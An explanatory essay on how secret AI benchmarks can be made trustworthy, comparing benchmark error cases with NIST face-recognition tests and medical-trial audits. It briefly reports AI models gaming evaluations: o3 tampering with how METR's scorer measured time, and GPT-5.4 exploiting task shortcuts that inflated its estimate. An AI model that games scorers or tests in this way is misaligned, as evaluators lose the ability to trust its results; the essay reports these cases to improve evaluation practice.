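Outsiders have found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 public questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, and another asks about the tendons of a hummingbird (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*). The test's makers drew on more than 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes (Gabor, *Every Benchmark is Broken*).

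FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, became suspicious of the chemistry and biology questions. Its experts and software compared the answers with the scientific literature and found that published evidence directly contradicted about 29 per cent of them. Scale AI then did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18 per cent. Both figures are high for a test meant to represent the limits of expert knowledge. Anyone with the right expertise can examine the two companies' disagreement by reading a disputed question and looking up the evidence.

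FutureHouse put much of the blame on how the organisers had collected questions. The organisers screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which made it easier for bad ones to get through. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones, the screening leaves 190 sound questions. Nearly all of the 50 bad ones also survive, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The error rate rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent. Any evaluator who keeps only the questions that models fail will have this problem, whether the test is public or secret.

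The blogger ddxgz points out that Humanity's Last Exam also has a private held-out set. If the organisers wrote and checked those questions in the same way as the public ones, they may contain similar errors. Readers of FrontierMath had only a dozen public problems from which to judge the private ones.

Outsiders exposed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam within about eight months, while Epoch took 18 months to announce the scale of the errors in FrontierMath. These times are hard to compare, because a chemistry fact can be easier to check than a long mathematical argument, and Epoch had better AI reviewers in 2026 than FutureHouse had in 2025. The cases differ more clearly in access, since FutureHouse needed nobody's permission to check the exam, while an outsider who suspected errors in FrontierMath's answer key would have needed Epoch's help and OpenAI's written consent.

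### When the evaluator sells training data

Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that even an accurate test can favour some developers over others. Their paper is about private data curators, which are companies that write hidden test questions and employ their own experts to judge the answers. Many of the developers these companies test are also their customers, as with Scale AI and its SEAL leaderboards.

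Their first concern is a conflict of interest. A curator that depends on a few large customers has a reason not to embarrass them, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions for signs of favouritism. Handling such conflicts in general is a matter for rules on independence.

Their other concern is that a curator's experts can favor a customer's model without meaning to. Suppose the experts prefer long, cautious answers with plenty of headings. When they write training examples for a customer, the customer's model learns to answer in that style. If the same experts, or others hired and trained in the same way, later judge a hidden test, they will tend to prefer that model. This gives it an advantage that has little to do with its ability, even though no test question has leaked.

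The mechanism is plausible, and the fine-tuning experiment by Singh and colleagues with Chatbot Arena data supports part of it. The size of the effect probably depends on how much judgment the marking requires. It should be small on a test like FrontierMath, where software checks a definite answer, and larger when the marking relies on people or a rubric to assess whether a model properly refused a dangerous request. Safety evaluators who rely on experts should therefore disclose whether those experts have also produced training data for the developer.

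### Public tests have errors too

Publishing the questions would address some of these complaints, but public tests have many faults too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks from the previous ten years and lists problems including contamination, gaming, poor documentation, and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Publishing a test doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to look for these problems.

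Errors can survive for years even in a test that anyone can read. MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, has been one of the most widely used measures of language models since 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions, examined 69 disputed ones, and found that the answer key was wrong on 63. Those errors affect about 1 per cent of the questions they ran, far below FrontierMath's rate, but they had lasted through six years of heavy public use.

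Researchers at Stanford look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then have a language model assess them before a person does. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that 84 per cent of the questions they flagged across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. An evaluator could check a secret test this way without showing the questions to outsiders, much as Epoch reviewed FrontierMath. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know whether anyone has checked the questions, unless the evaluator lets vetted readers see them. Epoch now also audits other groups' tests through Benchmark Reviews, an initiative that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

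Reading the questions would not reveal every fault either. Gabor describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave o3 a task that involved making code run faster and caught it tampering with how the scorer measured time. The task was reasonable and the score looked good, so the evidence of cheating was in what the model did during the run.

Epoch's latest mathematics test has no reference solutions that could leak or be wrong. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent) with a budget of $300 per problem.

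This test can still contain mistakes, because a conjecture may be translated into Lean incorrectly. Epoch AI took 50 translations from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18, and it warns that its staff are not Lean experts. But the conjectures are public, so mathematicians can check the translations. The test will also lose problems as people or models solve them and the proofs are published.

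Few safety evaluators can copy this design. Hacking tests like Zero Energy come close to it because they need no reference answer. But a question about dangerous pathogens still needs an answer key written by an expert, and that key has to stay secret.

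## What can an evaluator publish without giving the test away?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition software on secret photographs for more than twenty years. Outsiders may not browse the photos, but NIST publishes a great deal about them. In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In one-to-many tests, it searches a gallery of up to 12 million people for a match, as police might with a mugshot. NIST long called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and now calls this part of it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

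### Face recognition tests at NIST

The photos come from US agencies' working databases. For a 2019 study of how accuracy varies between groups of people, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, according to Security Magazine. They included mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers at the border. NIST withholds its images from developers, so they cannot train or test on them. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), NIST's Patrick Grother calls this the gold standard because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat". One exception is a set of 2.5 million press and amateur photos that NIST took from the internet. Developers don't know which photos are in the set, but they may have trained on some of them.

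Developers send their software to NIST, so NIST never has to send them the photos. They wrap the software in a published interface, compile it so that NIST can run it without seeing how it works, and encrypt it for delivery. NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and to use it only for the agreed test.

The rules also make it hard to hide a bad result. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* bans anonymous entries and commits the agency to publishing all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw and leave no record only before NIST receives the software. In the main tests, developers may submit once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Luck also matters less than on most AI tests, because the samples are so large. One mugshot test searches for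 154,549 people who are in the gallery. If an algorithm misses 0.1 per cent of them, the standard error is about 0.008 percentage points, so the best-scoring of 27 equally good entries would have a measured miss rate of about 0.08 per cent.

NIST describes its test photos in enough detail for readers to find weaknesses in the data. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) covers the main mugshot set, about 27 million photos of 12.3 million people, which US police took between 2002 and 2017. It gives typical image sizes and a breakdown by sex and race, and it shows example photos from a separate public database. The race labels follow an FBI standard that counts Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban people as white. A reader can therefore tell, without seeing the mugshots, that these labels can't be used to check whether the software does worse on Hispanic people than on other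 people labeled white.

A good description did not guarantee good data, though. In February 2020, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka warned in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that real databases contain unmatchable images, such as faces printed on clothing, and said they had built the mugshot trials to minimise the problem. A month later, NIST removed such images from its own test, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. The release notes, reproduced in their 2021 report of the same title, list profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Outsiders could not have found these images themselves, but they could learn from the notes that the earlier results had been too pessimistic, and why.

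Biometric Update's *NIST nominee pressed on AI standards facial recognition oversight* describes how federal agencies use the results when they assess systems. A NIST evaluation is also expected or required for many public and private contracts. Truong and colleagues attribute this trust partly to NIST's lack of a commercial stake. The agencies that supply the photos and support the work also use the technology, so they have good reason to want accurate results. They can also compare a NIST score with how the software performs in their own offices.

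The weakest of the six claims here is that the result applies to the product on sale, because developers may submit prototypes that they never bring to market. Error rates also depend on how the photos are taken. The best algorithms miss close to 0.1 per cent of people in good portrait photos, but Grother and colleagues report error rates often above 20 per cent on photos from self-service kiosks, even for the more accurate algorithms.

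NIST also keeps changing the tests. It closed them until September 2025, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that newcomers to the one-to-many test must now reach a minimum accuracy on the one-to-one test. Because NIST announces such changes, a buyer can tell when two scores come from different versions of a test.

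### AILuminate's three sets of prompts

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a similar approach for chatbots. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often a system gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Developers can prepare with a set of practice prompts, some of which anyone can download. The official grade comes from about 12,000 hidden prompts, and MLCommons keeps a further set in reserve.

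The evaluator can use the reserve to check for leaks. If a system does much better on the regular hidden prompts than on the reserve, its developer may have trained on the regular ones. But if the developer hosts the system, running the check shows the developer the reserve prompts too, so the check works properly only once per developer.

MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions, which explain what counts as a violation, and the rules for its five grades. A system earns "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers are violations. The other grades compare it with a reference system built from small open models. "Very Good" means less than 0.5 times as many violations as the reference system, "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, "Fair" means up to 3 times as many, and "Poor" means more than that.

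Outsiders can find problems in these rules without reading a hidden prompt. A system that refused every request would get the top grade, "Excellent", because the benchmark counts only unsafe answers. Even a small rate of grading errors could also keep a safe system from getting that grade, which allows at most 11 violations on 12,000 prompts. If the language models used as graders mistakenly flagged 1% of safe answers, a system with no violations would appear to have 120.

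Grading errors can affect the other grades too. Suppose the reference system breaks the rules 1 per cent of the time and another system does so 4 per cent of the time. The second system should get a "Poor". But with the same 1 per cent of false alarms, the measured rates would be about 2 and 5 per cent. The second system would seem to break the rules only two and a half times as often as the reference, and would get a "Fair". Anyone interpreting a grade therefore needs to know how often the grader is wrong. MLCommons lists uncertainty in the grader among the benchmark's limitations.

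If the practice prompts resemble the hidden ones, a developer can train a model to recognise the style and refuse, without making it safer when a real user phrases a request differently. The experiment with Chatbot Arena data showed how much a familiar format can help a model's score. Comparing scores on the practice and hidden prompts would catch a model that had memorised particular prompts, but probably not one that had learned the style.

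### What exams and face tests can't teach

Readers who know how a test was built still don't know what its scores predict. The College Board addresses this for the SAT by comparing scores with grades from all four years of college. Colleges assign those grades, so the College Board is checking its secret questions against an outcome it does not control. Truong and colleagues note that the College Board breaks the results down by demographic group and that outside specialists review the exam.

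An evaluator of hacking ability could do something similar by comparing a model's score with its success on other groups' networks. For questions about dangerous pathogens, the real-world outcome is the disaster the test is meant to help prevent, so the evaluator would have to use a substitute, such as whether the model helps people with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty.

The secrecy that the SAT and NIST rely on also fails when a developer hosts its own chatbot during a test, because the developer can log every question. Students remember only some of the SAT's questions, and NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT.

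An evaluator may also have to describe a small test more vaguely than a large one. A description of 27 million mugshots reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But a detailed list of the topics covered by a hundred questions about pathogens could show a developer what to train on and a malicious reader which steps the experts consider hardest.

### Ten things a report can disclose

Within those limits, an evaluator can publish all of the following for most secret tests.

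| Disclosure | Claims it supports | What outsiders still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| How experts wrote and reviewed the questions | Sound content | Whether the reviewers missed errors |
| Number of questions | Sound content, complete report | Whether the questions cover the subject |
| Error bars | Sound content | Whether the answer key is right |
| Sample questions | Sound content | Whether the samples are typical |
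| Model version, tools, safeguards and computing budget | Run as described, applies to the model in use | Whether the developer has since changed the model |
| Number of runs | Complete report | Whether there were others |
| Failed and excluded runs, with reasons | Complete report, run as described | Whether the reasons came after the results |
| Grader's agreement with human experts | Sound content, run as described | Whether the experts were right |
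| Version history | Fixed in advance | Whether the evaluator recorded every change |
| Funding, and who has had access to the data | Unseen by the developer | Whether anyone leaked or logged the questions |

The table is least helpful on whether the developer saw the test. A statement about access covers only the access the evaluator knows about. Disclosing funding doesn't prove or disprove any of the six claims, but it shows readers who might have asked for favours.

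Error bars on a test score don't account for wrong answers in the key. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. This is the range to expect on similar questions, assuming the answer key is correct. Narrow error bars on the original FrontierMath would therefore not have revealed that 42 per cent of its problems needed correction or removal.

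The institute adds that a second model's score of 87 might not be a real improvement, because the two intervals overlap. An evaluator can make this comparison more precise, without revealing any questions, by publishing how many questions only one of the two models answered correctly. The four-point lead could come from four such questions, all answered correctly by the second model. Two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The same lead could also come from 30 such questions, with the second model ahead 17 to 13, and equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

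Sample questions are most useful when the evaluator draws them at random. If 42 per cent of a test's questions are faulty, the chance that a random dozen are all sound is about 1 in 700. Readers would still have to recognise the faults, which Epoch's reviewers mostly failed to do when they checked a random sample. Even if readers found nothing wrong with a dozen questions, the true error rate could be as high as 22 per cent.

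Excluding runs can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of tasks GPT-5.4 could complete with a given reliability, measured in human working time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks, and when METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgment.

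The computing budget matters most when a model fails. OpenAI cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower limit on what the model could do.

### Current guidance for evaluators

Three bodies published advice on evaluation practice or reporting in mid-2026. The broadest is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, was completed in July and is mostly about running a test properly. The network advises evaluators to record the model's settings and whether its safeguards are on, run several trials per question, label each version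 of the test, and check any AI grader against human judgments on a representative sample. It also advises them to report uncertainty and keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions.

The network also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a secret test of 300 questions, that leaves 60 to 90 for the final score. At a score of 50 per cent, the standard error would rise from 2.9 points with all 300 questions to between 5.3 and 6.5. For a small test, it would probably be better to use a smaller share of the questions for tuning.

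This document leaves out much of what outsiders need, including how to build a test and interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, so it wouldn't cover Zero Energy. The logs it recommends would help outsiders only if someone other than the evaluator could read them.

Canada's institute, a member of the network, says evaluators should at least disclose the test's purpose, the method, the model and settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold dangerous material, successful techniques for getting around safeguards, and test sets that could contaminate training. Instead of publishing dangerous data, they can explain how they created and validated it and perhaps publish synthetic examples.

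The Canadian AI Safety Institute also distinguishes between audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments may get sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix its model. This is sensible, but it gives the developer more information than it gives most of the people who have to judge the model's safety.

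OpenAI gives the most detailed advice on how to get a model to do its best. It wants reports to state what claim the test supports, what the tasks involve, which system the evaluator tested, how large the budget was, how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and how it checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance. Much of this works against a developer that wants its model to look harmless, because better testing tends to find more of a model's dangerous abilities. But finding more ability can also help sell a model.

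Other parts of the advice suit OpenAI better. Its closing list of what reports should include has no item for funding, conflicts of interest or error bars. A report on FrontierMath could have followed that list and still left out that OpenAI had paid for the problems and owned them. OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent. That is reasonable for testing OpenAI's models, since customers use them that way. But OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common tool for comparing different companies' models, and its own models may have an advantage in software it built.

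### The evaluator's word

All these disclosures still come from the evaluator. Someone willing to invent a score could also invent the number of runs and the grader's accuracy.

Published details make a false report harder to sustain, partly because they have to agree with one another. For example, a score of 44 per cent on 53 questions is impossible, because 23 correct answers give 43 per cent and 24 give 45. Checks like this catch honest mistakes as well as made-up results.

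Specific statements also give insiders something to contradict. Epoch said nothing about who owned FrontierMath, and the arrangement came to light only when a contractor complained. If Epoch had stated publicly that no developer had access, many more people at Epoch and OpenAI would have known the statement was false. NIST has an advantage because dozens of rival companies take its tests, and each can compare the published result with its own measurements. A safety institute that tests three or four companies' models has fewer companies to check its results, and they may be reluctant to argue publicly that their models are more dangerous than the institute found.

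Developers and staff can expose a missing run or a false statement about funding. They are less help with problems the evaluator hasn't noticed, such as the T-shirts and tattoos in NIST's mugshots, because somebody has to look at the data to find them.

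## How does medicine let outsiders check results from closed patient data?

Medical researchers can't publish their patients' records, so readers often have to trust results from data they will never see. In May 2020, two of the most respected medical journals each published a paper based on a database that only one small company could inspect. The authors had retracted both papers by 5 June.

### The Surgisphere papers

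The company, Surgisphere, said it had gathered electronic records from hundreds of hospitals around the world. The BMJ reports that the first of the two papers, in the New England Journal of Medicine, found no link between two common types of blood pressure drug and a higher risk of harm in people with covid-19. It reports that the second, published in The Lancet on 22 May, covered about 96,000 patients and linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to more deaths and more dangerous heart rhythms. The World Health Organization (WHO) suspended its own hydroxychloroquine trial because of the Lancet paper and announced nine days later that it would resume, according to the South China Morning Post.

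Other researchers quickly noticed that the Lancet paper didn't name the hospitals. CIDRAP News' *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows* reports their objection that such studies usually name the hospitals and often include investigators from them as co-authors. Some of the paper's numbers also didn't match public records. It counted 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong continent.

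The three Lancet authors from outside Surgisphere then commissioned an independent audit. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) describes how it ended. The auditors asked for the full dataset, the contracts with client hospitals and an earlier audit report. Surgisphere refused, saying that the transfer would break its confidentiality agreements. The auditors withdrew, and the three authors asked for a retraction because they could no longer vouch for the data. The other paper was also retracted at its authors' request, and they admitted that not all of them had been able to see the raw data.

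The retractions don't prove that the database was fake. Hospitals do impose confidentiality terms, so an honest company might also have refused the auditors. But the same terms would shield invented data, so outsiders can't tell from a refusal whether the data is real. A data holder who expects to need an audit should agree on the terms with its clients before it collects the data. An evaluator who signs a contract with a developer should do the same, as Epoch found when it needed OpenAI's consent to show anyone else the FrontierMath problems.

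### Protections built into a drug trial

Surgisphere's papers drew on existing hospital records. Clinical trials, in which researchers decide who gets which treatment, have several protections that those papers lacked.

The earliest check is registration. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before the first patient joins. The entry lists the treatments, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. The registry keeps each dated version, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. Researchers also write a longer statistical analysis plan, which specifies details such as how to count patients who drop out.

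Registering a trial's planned outcomes helps only if somebody compares them with the published ones. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford did this for 67 trials in five leading journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. AISI approves experiments before a model arrives, which resembles having an analysis plan without a public registry.

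Blinding keeps people's hopes from influencing the data. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) describes an antidepressant trial in which the company hid several kinds of tablet inside identical bluish-green capsules. Once the last results are in, staff correct errors in the database and lock it before they learn who took what and run the planned analysis. Corrections after that point are suspect, because the person making them can see how they change the result. An AI evaluator can do much the same by hiding from its graders which model wrote each answer.

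While everyone else in a trial is blinded, a data monitoring committee watches for harm. It is a small group of experts, independent of the trial's sponsor, who see the confidential results as they accumulate. Two of these committees were at work while the Lancet paper was being discredited. According to *COVID-19 therapeutics*, WHO announced on 4 June that its trial's committee had reviewed the deaths so far and saw no reason to change the trial. The next day, after a further review by their own committee, the leaders of the British RECOVERY trial stopped giving hydroxychloroquine to new patients because it did not reduce deaths. Within two weeks of the Lancet paper, both committees had examined real patients' data on the same question without having to publish any of the records.

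A regulator may repeat the analysis. Companies that apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally submit data on each patient, and the agency's statisticians run their own calculations. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has traditionally relied more on the companies' analyses but began a pilot with patient-level data in 2022.

### Nine patients out of 331

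These protections can all be in place and still fail. In 2021, the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease of the small blood vessels, based on a single trial with 331 patients. The trial had a written analysis plan and a blinded committee that judged whether each patient was in remission. Under its rules, the committee could not judge any patient again after unblinding.

The FDA describes what it believes happened in a Federal Register notice (2026). ChemoCentryx, the company that developed the drug, locked the database, unblinded it and ran the planned analysis. The drug did not do significantly better than the comparison treatment on sustained remission, which the FDA had required for it to be considered for approval. Staff who could see the results then picked nine patients for the committee to judge again. They checked beforehand that changing the verdict on five patients who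 had taken the drug would make the result significant. The committee changed all five verdicts, and the company submitted the new analysis without mentioning the old one.

Those five were about 3 per cent of the patients who took the drug. An FDA statistician repeating the analysis on the submitted data would have got the same result as the company, because the change came before the data reached the agency. Rheum Live (2026) reports that the trial's academic authors had not known about the change either.

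In May 2025, the second round of judging became public when shareholders suing ChemoCentryx for securities fraud filed an expert's report that described it. The FDA then demanded a full account, including emails and raw data. Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but maintained that the new verdicts were appropriate and the data accurate. The FDA had more leverage than Surgisphere's auditors, who could only ask for documents, because Amgen needed the agency's approval to keep selling the drug in the United States.

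The New England Journal of Medicine has since retracted the trial paper. The EU revoked the drug's authorisation in August 2026, as Kansteiner (2026) reports in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), barred the drug for new patients from 1 September and plans to revoke its authorisation in March 2027. The FDA has also proposed to withdraw approval. RheumNow reports that Amgen strongly disagrees and has sent the agency new data to support its request for a hearing.

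Even if the committee judged all nine patients correctly the second time, the way the company chose them was enough to bias the result. The same can happen in an AI test. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 questions, and a grader rechecking answers reverses 6 per cent of its decisions at random. If the evaluator has only the failures rechecked, the score rises by three points on average. If the grader rechecks every answer, the gains and losses cancel out on average. An evaluator correcting its marking should therefore re-mark every answer or a random sample, and publish the original score as well.

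### The EMA's clinical reports

Outsiders can catch some misreporting without any patient records if they can read the company's full report to the regulator. These reports, called clinical study reports, can run to thousands of pages and include the protocol, the analysis plan and many results that journals never publish. Campaigners pressed for their release after failing to get them from the maker of the flu drug Tamiflu. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) discuss this case in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*.

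The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided in 2010 to share documents it held. In 2014 it adopted a further policy, under which it began to publish clinical reports itself, covering applications made from January 2015. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (Siebert, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) explains that the policy's second step was to release data on individual patients, but that the agency had still set no date for this. Publication of the clinical reports also stalled when Brexit forced the EMA to move from London to Amsterdam, although the agency kept publishing reports on covid-19 products. It restarted regular publication in September 2023, at first for medicines with new active substances.

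Before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a drug company's clinical report, the company proposes cuts to protect patients' privacy and its trade secrets, and the EMA reviews those cuts. An AI evaluator could similarly publish its full internal report with the dangerous passages removed, if someone other than the evaluator or the developer checked the cuts.

### A request for patient data, step by step

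Researchers who need the patient records themselves can apply to a data-sharing platform. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project handles requests for data from trials run by Johnson & Johnson and a few other companies.

The researchers first submit a proposal in which they name the trials they want, state their question and planned analysis, and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest. The company checks whether it has the data and can share them without identifying patients. YODA then judges whether the proposal has a scientific purpose, and its decision is final. The researchers therefore don't need the company's approval for a study that might make its drug look worse. On Vivli, a larger non-profit platform, the data's owner can review requests itself or leave them to an independent panel.

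Once YODA approves a proposal, the researchers sign an agreement not to identify any patient or use the data for anything else. They work through a remote desktop on a secure server, much as researchers do with confidential government statistics. They can analyse individual records there but can't download them. When they finish, they ask to export their tables and charts, and staff check that these don't reveal information about individual patients. YODA publishes the approved proposals, so the public can see who looked at which trials and why, and it expects the researchers to publish their findings.

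This system offers data from many trials, but researchers rarely use it to check results. Siebert and colleagues counted about 8,000 trials on YODA, Vivli and Clinical Study Data Request in November 2019. They identified 88 publications based on the data, and only three re-analyzed the original trial. Most researchers asked new questions instead. Anyone who sets up controlled access to a secret AI test should therefore also pay somebody to check the results.

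Individual researchers' promises to share data work less well than platforms. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) looked at 487 trials in three leading journals. Researchers declared in 334 papers that they would share data, but only two of those papers had anonymised patient data on the journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials from before a new data-sharing policy with 65 from after it and found no link between the policy and sharing.

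### What re-analysis found in Study 329

The best-known re-analysis overturned a trial's conclusion. In the 1990s, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents a placebo, paroxetine (Paxil) or an older antidepressant. A 2001 paper presented paroxetine as safe and effective for depressed adolescents.

Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial according to its original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter clinically. The only significant results in the 2001 paper came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this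 plan but never received it.

That internal report compared the drugs with the placebo on 28 measures, with two comparisons for each measure and two ways of handling missing patients, making 112 comparisons in total. If neither drug had any effect, five or six of these would still have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance, and about half of those would have favoured a drug.

The re-analysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine. To establish this, the team needed the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's visits. After negotiation, GSK put about 77,000 pages of them on a remote desktop, roughly 280 per patient. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the team used the forms of 34 per cent of the patients and reclassified some events, including ones that the company had labelled "mood lability" but the team considered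 suicidal. Someone working from the company's table of side effects would have relied on its labels. The equivalent of these forms for an AI test is the complete record of what the model wrote and did. A table of passes and failures would not have revealed that o3 had tampered with METR's timer.

GSK denied that the 2001 paper was false or misleading. The journal attached a warning to the paper only in 2025 and was still reviewing it in April 2026. That month, Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that a court had dismissed a lawsuit to force a retraction.

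### How often conclusions change

Study 329 was already notorious when Le Noury and colleagues chose it, so it can't show how common such problems are. Three broader surveys had very different results.

Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched for every published re-analysis of patient data from a trial in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014). They found 37 re-analyses, 13 of which led to a different conclusion about which patients, or how many, doctors should treat. For *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues requested data from 37 trials published in two journals that require data sharing, and repeated the main analysis wherever they got the data. Siebert and colleagues took a random sample of 62 trials that had supported drug approvals in the EU. Their analyst worked from the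 protocol without seeing the company's results.

| Survey | Sample | Usable data obtained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* | 37 published re-analyses | Not applicable | 13 changed the conclusion (35%) |
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 trials | 17 (46%) | 14 fully reproduced, 2 had discrepancies but the same conclusion, 1 lacked a clear enough method to repeat |
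| Siebert and colleagues | 62 trials | 10 (16%) | All 10 reproduced |

John Ioannidis, who worked on the first two surveys, says in Oncology News' *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say Stanford researchers* that the 35 per cent may be partly an artefact, because a re-analysis that merely confirms the original is hard to publish. The figure is also not an error rate, because some re-analysts were asking a new question. One re-analysis reached a different conclusion because it used an updated blood-test threshold for starting treatment. Only five of the 37 re-analyses came from entirely independent teams.

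The other two surveys probably overstate how reliable trials are. Researchers who are confident in their results may be more willing to share data, and nobody knows what the missing trials would have shown. The ten out of ten result also comes from a small sample. Even if a quarter of the trials with available data had conclusions that did not hold up, ten chosen at random would all pass about 6 per cent of the time. Naudet and colleagues add that the data they received had already been cleaned and coded, which left little room for a different answer. Tavneos would probably have passed such a check.

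Getting the data was the larger obstacle. Siebert and colleagues waited a median of 253 days for the trial data they did receive. In the earlier survey, the median wait was only four days, but seven teams never answered, two stopped answering after agreeing to share, and six refused. None of them gave patient privacy as a reason.

Critics who can't get the data sometimes persuade the original researchers to run a new analysis for them. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis* describes a dispute over a trial on heat stress in farm workers. The researchers had promised to share their data on reasonable request but didn't, though they did repeat one analysis with a correction for the grouping of workers into crews. In one set of results, two of the three significant effects were then no longer significant. An AI evaluator could also run new analyses for critics without showing anyone a test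 question, for example by recalculating a score with a stricter rule for partial credit. The critics would still have to trust the evaluator to do the calculation properly. In the farm workers' case, the critics couldn't find out which software the researchers had used.

A re-analysis can be wrong too. Critics re-analysed PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and reported that the benefits had disappeared. The original researchers replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that the critics had used a superseded plan and only part of the data. They also said the critics had overcorrected for multiple comparisons by multiplying the p-values by five or six, when two would have been appropriate. Because both groups had data from the trial, they could argue about specific choices and not just about whom to trust.

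### Sending the model to the hospital

Hospitals use MedPerf to test medical AI models, such as programs that outline tumours on brain scans, without moving patient data. MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, runs the system. NIST similarly runs developers' face recognition software on its own machines, but MedPerf sends each model to many sites.

A committee first defines the task, the format of the data and the scoring method. Each hospital prepares its own scans accordingly, with experts' outlines as the reference answers. The developer packages its model so that it runs the same way on any machine. The hospital downloads the package, then runs it and scores the output on its own computers, so the scans never leave the hospital. It then looks at the scores and decides whether to send them to a central server. Alexandros Karargyris and colleagues, who described the system in 2023,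 report that one brain tumour contest used it to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

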